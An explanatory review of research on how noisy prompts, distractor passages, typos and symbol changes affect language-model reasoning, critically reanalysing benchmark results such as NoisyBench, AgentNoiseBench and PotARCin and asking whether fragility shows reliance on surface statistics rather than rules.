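A correctly spelled prompt can still contain irrelevant material. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built the NoisyBench benchmark from 11 existing sets of questions. They added a random document, a random conversation or a "hard negative", which is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

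The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the sets, the 2025 AIME and BBEH-Mini, a collection of difficult reasoning problems:

| Model | Task | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| | BBEH-Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
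| | BBEH-Mini | 55.3 | 50.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| | BBEH-Mini | 53.0 | 43.6 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Hard negatives halved Gemini's score on BBEH-Mini but hardly affected its AIME score. R1's AIME score fell more than its BBEH-Mini score. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences in the AIME rows mean little.

Across all 11 sets, Lee and colleagues report average losses from about 8% to 81%. The largest figure belongs to a small version of R1, and it depends heavily on how they calculated the average. They used the harmonic mean,

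$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the score on each of the $n$ sets. One very low score pulls this average down sharply. With hard negatives, the small R1 model scored only 0.8% on one set of customer-service tasks, which alone accounts for most of the sum in the denominator. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, a loss of 81%. The ordinary mean of the same scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary one. Either way the damage is considerable, but "up to 80%" makes it sound more general than it was.

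Another difficulty with any test of this kind is making sure that the added material is irrelevant. Suppose a problem asks for the income of a baker who makes 40 rolls and sells them at $2 each. A detail that six rolls have seeds doesn't change the answer of $80. But if the added detail is that six are burnt, a sensible reader might assume that she can't sell them and answer $68.

This ambiguity can make irrelevant details seem to harm performance more than they do. *GSM-Symbolic*, an influential paper on the fragility of mathematical reasoning, reported large drops in accuracy when problems included details that were meant to be irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It reproduced the original drops, but they became much smaller when problems in which the added detail could reasonably affect the answer were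 removed.

Lee and colleagues filtered their distractors to make sure that they gave no help, but this doesn't rule out that the hard negatives sometimes gave a good reason to change the answer. That is most likely with text that closely resembles the question. Random documents are very unlikely to give such a reason, so the smaller losses they cause are cleaner evidence of distraction.

### Training models to ignore noise, or to rewrite it

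Lee and colleagues also tried to make models more robust. They built a training set, NoisyInstruct, that mixes questions with distractors and useful hints. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. One version rewarded only correct answers. Another added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), which the model earns if it marks information as useful and a second model judges that this information matches the real hint.

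These are the average scores on NoisyBench with hard negatives, again using the harmonic mean:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Small R1 model | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Different prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Training on example answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| The same reward plus RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

RARE added about two points to each model's score. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the plain reward for correct answers. Training on example answers often worsened performance, which the researchers attribute to the models losing skills they already had.

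The most striking result in the paper seems to be a mistake. It reports that training with RARE raised Qwen3-4B's average score with random documents from 35.7 to 55.5. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores after training is 44.6, so the improvement is about 25% instead of 55%.

A model can also clean up the prompt before solving the problem. *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added noise like that found in real users' messages to grade-school mathematics problems. This lowered the accuracy of open models such as Llama and Qwen more than that of closed commercial models. When models first filtered out irrelevant details and reorganised the key points, results improved by 2–12% with prompting alone, 4–13% with training on examples and 3–25% with reinforcement learning.

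Rewriting worked much less well on typing errors. In the typing-error study, when Llama-3.1-8B tried to repair its own prompts, it recovered half of the accuracy it had lost on GSM8K to wrong keys and none of what it had lost to swapped letters. On BoolQ, the attempted repairs lowered its accuracy from 73% to 13%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. That can't fully explain it, because guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions. Many of the outputs probably didn't contain a usable answer.

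A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost on BoolQ when the typos came from hitting the wrong key. When letters were swapped, it lowered accuracy further on both BoolQ and GSM8K because it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the wrong real one. These results are consistent with the gains on GSM-Noise, since rewriting can help when a messy prompt still contains all the necessary information, but it can't restore a missing number and may introduce new errors.

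For ARC puzzles, the equivalent would be to ask a model to clean the noisy grids before looking for a rule. That would be harder than cleaning up a mathematics problem, because a solver may need some idea of the rule to notice that a stray cell is wrong.

### Does longer reasoning help under noise?

Reasoning can raise a model's accuracy on noisy prompts while also increasing the drop from its accuracy on clean ones. When GPT-4o answered GSM8K problems directly, it scored 42% with clean text and 40% with swapped letters. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 90% and 70%, so the drop grew from 2 points to 20 even though it solved far more of the misspelled problems.

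In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added noise to agent tasks, both in users' messages, such as contradictory instructions, and in the results from software tools, such as failures or false information. Across 24 models, performance fell by an average of 20.8%, and noise from tools did more harm than noise from users. The noise was deliberately severe. The researchers tuned the program that generated it to reduce a strong model's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

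They concluded that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that models with reasoning switched on were less robust in most scenarios. But they measured robustness as relative change. Their raw scores on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer, look better for reasoning. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in four of the seven models that they tested both ways:

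| Model | Reasoning off, no noise | Reasoning off, tool noise | Reasoning on, no noise | Reasoning on, tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 57 | 34 | 87 | 56 |
| GLM-4.6 | 74 | 48 | 75 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 48 | 73 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 | 31 | 58 | 31 |

With tool noise, reasoning raised the success rate of five of the seven models and left the other two unchanged. Those five also lost a smaller share of their original performance with reasoning on. At least on these tasks, switching on reasoning was a good idea with or without noise.

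GPT-5.4's results on prompts with typing errors are the main evidence that reasoning can lower accuracy on noisy prompts, not just increase the drop from clean ones. When the prompts contained wrong-key typos, the model answered 75.8% correctly with reasoning on and 81.5% with it off. The difference was 23 answers out of 400, mostly on one task.

Lee and colleagues found that when a distractor was more similar to the question, models wrote longer chains of reasoning and got fewer answers right. They describe this as a case in which more reasoning leads to worse performance, but the similar distractors could have caused both changes, just as harder matrix puzzles could have made o3-mini both wordier and less accurate. Distractor length does not explain the longer reasoning, since longer distractors did not lead to longer answers.

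Two studies suggest how long reasoning could go wrong. Wang and colleagues read models' reasoning and found that the models often treated noise as an important clue, then built an elaborate argument around it. Lee and colleagues found that attention to the distracting text was higher when a small Qwen model answered incorrectly, although that doesn't establish which caused the other.

A model's own reasoning can also distract it. In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues had models solve several unrelated mathematics problems in one response, with no scrambling, and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. In the three models whose internal activity the researchers examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems and their solutions. Some responses also reached the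 length limit, so attention may not be the only cause. Failed attempts might interfere in a similar way when a solver tries many possible rules for one puzzle, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Easy questions that a model must get right every time

Even the best current models occasionally get easy questions wrong when the questions contain no deliberate noise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

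The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. But when they had to get all four related prompts right, their average score was 85.8%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

Independent errors would explain most of this gap even if the variations made no difference. A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time. The lower score is a useful measure of reliability, but it isn't evidence that changing the wording or layout made the models less accurate.

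The questions are also harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. This selection makes the exam better at finding weaknesses, but the scores underestimate how reliable models are on elementary questions in general.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is consistent with the experiments in which models often misread pictures of ARC grids. The exam's list of categories includes analogies based on abstract relationships, which are the closest match to the puzzles in the noise studies, but the final version contains no such prompts.

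## Does fragility show reliance on surface statistics instead of rules?

When GPT-4o failed noisy ARC puzzles that it had solved without noise, Khandalkar and colleagues concluded that it relied on memorised patterns. Many people draw similar conclusions from other perturbations. The argument behind them has three steps:

1. A solver that uses the rule will keep its accuracy when a change leaves the rule intact.
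2. The model loses accuracy after such a change.
3. Therefore, the model does not use the rule.

The argument is valid, but both of its premises are doubtful in many of the experiments. Even where they hold, they show only that the model does not use the rule, and it could be relying on something other than surface statistics.

### Would a solver with the rule keep its accuracy?

A solver that uses rules is sure to stay accurate when its input changes only if it is ideal and has enough evidence. Wrong demonstrations can remove evidence that even an ideal solver needs. Longer grids and unfamiliar orders don't change the evidence, but they add steps, so a solver that occasionally slips will make more mistakes. People also inferred worse rules when one of eight demonstrations was wrong, and nobody takes that as proof that people lack rules.

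A more careful version of the argument treats a fall in accuracy as evidence instead of proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the fall is if the model relies on surface statistics than if it uses rules. Suppose a certain kind of noise would hurt 90% of solvers that rely on surface statistics and 60% of solvers that use rules but make slips. A fall then multiplies the odds in favour of surface statistics by only 1.5. If a consistent change of symbols would also hurt 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second, a fall would multiply the odds by 9. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fall after a harmless change is stronger evidence than a fall under heavy noise.

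### How often do answers change when nothing else does?

The second premise needs a baseline, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. In their ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues ran three models three times each on the same 48 test inputs. o3 was right all three times or wrong all three times on 81.3% of the inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 72.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 52.1%.

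These figures can be converted into the consistency score that Li and colleagues used for noise. If three right-or-wrong outcomes are not all the same, exactly one of the three pairs of runs agrees. With $s$ for the share of inputs with the same outcome in all three runs, the average agreement between two runs is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{3}$$

This gives 88% for o3, 82% for Gemini and 68% for Claude. Claude's score without noise is slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1's 70% on the noisy Atbash ciphers, so R1's score may not be a sign of instability. The models and tasks differ, though, so this doesn't prove that noise had no effect on R1.

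Total accuracy varies much less between runs than individual results do. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 passed a strict test on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, although the result changed on 81 puzzles. Random variation therefore can't explain a large fall in total accuracy, such as DeepSeek-V3's on Caesar ciphers.

### Partial rules and misapplied rules

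A model that loses accuracy after a fair change may still have found the rule and made a mistake in applying it. Jiao and colleagues found traces of the true operator inside small models even when one demonstration was false, so a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model missed the evidence for the right one.

A model may also have a rule that works for some inputs and fails for others. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the demonstrations of their 1,600 new puzzles. It solved all ten test inputs in only 2% of the puzzles when trained on three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58.3% when trained on 24. The test inputs were the same in both cases, so the network could handle many of the transformations but had not learned them fully from three examples.

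A model could also work out a rule for one puzzle and use a shortcut on the next. An average drop in accuracy would then be weak evidence of how it solved either one.

### The best case for surface statistics

The argument that fragility shows reliance on surface statistics is strongest when a change hurts models but not people. In Lewis and Mitchell's experiment, moving the blank in a digit matrix lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 percentage points, while people did slightly better, which suggests that the change didn't make the puzzle harder. Changing the alphabet in the simplest letter-string problems also lowered the GPT models' accuracy but not people's.

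The kinds of mistakes matter too. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes fell back on the ordinary alphabet, which random slips would not favour.

Still, a change that is easy for people may be hard for a language model that uses rules. Counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet may be one example, as Webb and colleagues argued, and filling a blank in the middle of a text may be another. The comparison with people is therefore good evidence that the older models' skill depended on familiar formats, but weaker evidence that they used no rules.

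### Right answers from unintended rules

A more direct approach is to look at the rules models state along with their answers. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues judged whether each rule from o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the idea the puzzle's designers intended, fitted the demonstrations in some other way, or didn't fit them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated essentially that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fits all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test input.

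The table shows the rules behind correct answers, as percentages of each solver's correct grids. The models received text and could run Python code.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

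About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because many of the rules were unclear. If all the unclear rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, it would be 26%. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to sort by. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, but nobody has tested this.

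Gemini's rule fits neither side's account well. It is an exact procedure that a program could carry out, so it is hard to describe as just a regularity in how tokens occur together. But it depends on the digits, which are only labels for colours, so giving the colours different digits could change its answer. A model could therefore fail a symbol-swapping test even if it used an explicit rule every time.

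The models also made the opposite error, stating the intended rule but giving a wrong answer. This accounted for 29.6% of Claude's wrong text answers, 9.4% of o3's and 5.8% of Gemini's. Some of these Claude answers were correct grids in the wrong format, but in others Claude failed to apply the rule it had stated.

The rule a model states is limited evidence of how it produced its grid. In the text condition, the rule matched the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of cases, but a model could produce a grid some other way and then describe it accurately. When the researchers repeated the test without Python, each model's rule also stayed in the same category across all three runs on only 54% to 56% of the test inputs. Some of this variation probably comes from the judging, since pairs of judges agreed on about 85% of rules. Even so, a model sometimes seems to find the intended rule on one run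 and a different rule for the same puzzle on the next.

### Five ways to use a rule

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than solve one puzzle. *PotARCin* therefore tests five other uses of each ARC rule:

- Definition: write a Python program for the rule. It must work on the original puzzle and on about 300 further examples.
- Classification: decide which of five input-output pairs follow the rule, with no mistakes.
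- Constrained generation: create a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule while keeping it fairly close to the original.
- Inversion: find an input that would produce a given output.

Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that they wrote themselves. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved in the usual way, and the percentage on which it passed all five of the other tests:

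| Model | Public puzzles, usual test | Public puzzles, all five | New puzzles, usual test | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |

Part of each gap comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests on the same puzzle, so the gaps alone don't prove that the models fail to understand the rules they use. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five on 59% of puzzles. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4's scores on the individual tests ranged from 73.6% to 85.1%, fairly close to its 84.2% on the usual test.

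The researchers also checked whether five different tests find more failures than one test repeated five times. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything, using each test once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for repeating a single test five times. Most of these failures look like general unreliability, with only about five percentage points coming from the variety of tests.

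Beger and colleagues put more weight on contradictions. When a model had written a correct program but answered another test wrongly, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. When the other answer was right, the agreement was 99.1%. But this contrast is almost automatic, because a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer. It is more informative to ask how often a model with a correct program went wrong at all. The paper's counts, pooled over the five models, give these error rates:

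| Puzzles | Judging one pair | Creating a new pair | Inverting an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| New | 19% | 40% | 30% |

A model that could write a puzzle's rule as a program usually applied the rule correctly in the other tests when the puzzle was public, but failures were much more common on the new puzzles. Each test used a fresh prompt, so some of these failures may come from the model finding a different rule the second time.

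The models also often failed to reject plausible mistakes. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of the incorrect outputs that people had made. They may have inferred the rule only roughly, although some of those outputs might fit another rule that is consistent with the demonstrations.

Limited capacity probably explains part of the problem. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings. When they gave Claude no reasoning budget, it passed all five tests on 21.8% of the public puzzles, down from 37.6%. The leading models of December 2026 are also much stronger than the ones in this study.

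### Does it help to have seen ARC before?

The new puzzles in *PotARCin* were harder as well as unfamiliar, so the lower scores on them can't show how much familiarity had helped on the public set. *PotARCin* places the puzzles between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, but without a formal study of how people do on them.

Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours, such as green for 3, without being prompted to, which is good evidence that it has learned a lot about ARC. Chollet and colleagues argue that this kind of knowledge helps models even on private puzzles, if those are similar enough to the public ones, but they could not measure how much.

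The closest thing to a measurement comes from a preliminary test by Beger and colleagues. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark, such as ! for 0 and @ for 3, and ran GPT-5.2 twice with each version. The table shows the percentage of public evaluation puzzles it solved:

| Puzzles | Digits, first run | Digits, second run | Symbols, first run | Symbols, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
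| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 13.5 |

The average fell by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2, while repeated runs differed by less than 4 points. This is a better test than most in the noise studies, because the change destroys no evidence and the repeated runs provide a baseline for random variation. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to ARC's digits.

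That may be right, but models are also trained more on digits in general, which probably explains why GPT-3 lost accuracy with unfamiliar tokens even on newly generated puzzles. The swap therefore can't separate the effect of familiarity with ARC from the effect of familiarity with digits. GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 accuracy after the swap, so most of its success there did not depend on the usual notation.

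Models also score lower on new puzzles of the same general kind. Mondorf and colleagues found that eight reasoning models averaged 54.4% on ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31.2% on their new set based on the same concepts. Some of the new puzzles may be harder, particularly those about counting. Even if familiarity explains the gap, that wouldn't show that the models rely on surface statistics, since practice also helps people find and apply rules.

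### Looking for rules inside a model

Researchers can sometimes test for rules by changing a model's internal activity. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The task used two rules, ABA and ABB. After "cat dog cat" and "sun tree sun", for example, the model should complete "map key" with "map". The researchers chose the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together would not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

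Researchers found three groups of attention heads that seem to work in sequence. The first group marks each word with a role, A or B, according to which words match. The second uses the earlier examples to predict which role comes next. The third finds the word with that role in the final example.

To test this account, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word had different roles. The final "cat" has role A in "cat dog cat" and role B in "dog cat cat". They copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into the other. This shifted the model's preference towards the answer that the other rule would give, which should not have happened if those heads represented only the word. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Switching off less important heads in the same layers had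 no such effect until nearly all of them were off.

This is strong evidence that a language model can use something like a rule with variables. But the heads also kept some information about the particular words, which Yang and colleagues suggest could explain why models reason better about some content than other content. If so, a model could have a working mechanism for rules and still lose accuracy when the symbols change. The task is far simpler than an ARC puzzle, so the result doesn't show that models solve ARC this way.

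Training on the same kind of task can also produce a model that relies on surface statistics. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on ABA and ABB. In some training sets, half the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A model could then take a shortcut and infer ABA whenever the third token was one that always had role A. At test time, the researchers reversed the tokens' roles. This kept the rule and prompt length the same but made the shortcut give the wrong answer.

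Models trained on fixed roles failed this reversed test with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed it with a larger one, even when every token had a fixed role in training. The researchers also changed the internal signal for the third token's role and measured how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. This rate fell from 98% to almost zero as the share of tokens with fixed roles rose from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary test problems stayed close to perfect.

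In this experiment, fragility does show reliance on surface statistics, because the reversed test removes no evidence and adds no steps, and Li and Webb knew exactly which shortcut the training data allowed. Researchers who test commercial models rarely know which shortcuts the training data allowed. The experiment also shows that a model can change its method during training. Some models with small vocabularies first solved the task without the symbolic mechanism and developed it only after much more training.

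Other studies of model internals support weaker conclusions. Nishat and colleagues measured how widely small models spread their attention over the test grid in two selected puzzles. The models had solved both puzzles after training on large grids and neither after training on small ones. In T5Gemma, attention became much more concentrated in the later layers after training on large grids. In Qwen3-1.7B, it looked nearly the same after either kind of training. Concentrated attention is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has learned the rule.

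Nishat and colleagues also blocked attention to whole sections of a prompt, such as the demonstrations, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. This can show that a section matters at a certain layer, but not what the model computes from it, and they don't claim to have found a causal mechanism. Yang and colleagues could conclude more because they predicted which answer a particular change would produce.

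Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity on ARC-style puzzles groups by operation. When they compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike, the grouping score fell from 73.4% to 71.6%, so visual similarity doesn't explain most of the grouping. But the evidence is still correlational, because they have not yet changed this activity to see whether the model's answers change.

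### Which results can tell the explanations apart?

In the table below, "rule use" means the model finds the intended rule and applies it reliably. "Limited capacity" means the model can find the rule but often misreads the input or misapplies the rule. The same model may fit different columns on different puzzles.

| Result | Under rule use | Under surface statistics | Under limited capacity | What it can separate |
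|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with wrong demonstrations | May fall, especially without a warning | Falls | Falls | Very little, unless an ideal solver would still find the answer |
| Accuracy after a consistent change of symbols | Stays about the same | Falls, often with errors that follow the old convention | May fall, with more varied errors | Rule use from the other two; the types of error help to separate those |
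| Accuracy on larger grids | Stays about the same | Falls most on sizes missing from training | Falls as the number of cells grows | Rule use from the other two; varying the training sizes helps to separate those |
| Stated rule or program compared with the answer | Both right | Answer right, rule wrong or tied to the notation | Rule right, answer wrong | All three, if the stated rule is the one the model used |
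| Five other uses of the same rule | Passes nearly all | Solves the usual puzzle but fails other uses | Fails unpredictably, including when the same test is repeated | Rule use from the other two; repeated tests help to separate those |
| Public puzzles compared with new ones of equal difficulty | Similar scores | Much better on public puzzles | Similar scores, both lower | Surface statistics from the other two, if practice alone doesn't explain the gap |
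| Changing an internal signal for a role or rule | Answer changes as the rule predicts | No consistent change | Answer often changes as predicted, with some errors | Surface statistics from the other two, but only for the task tested |
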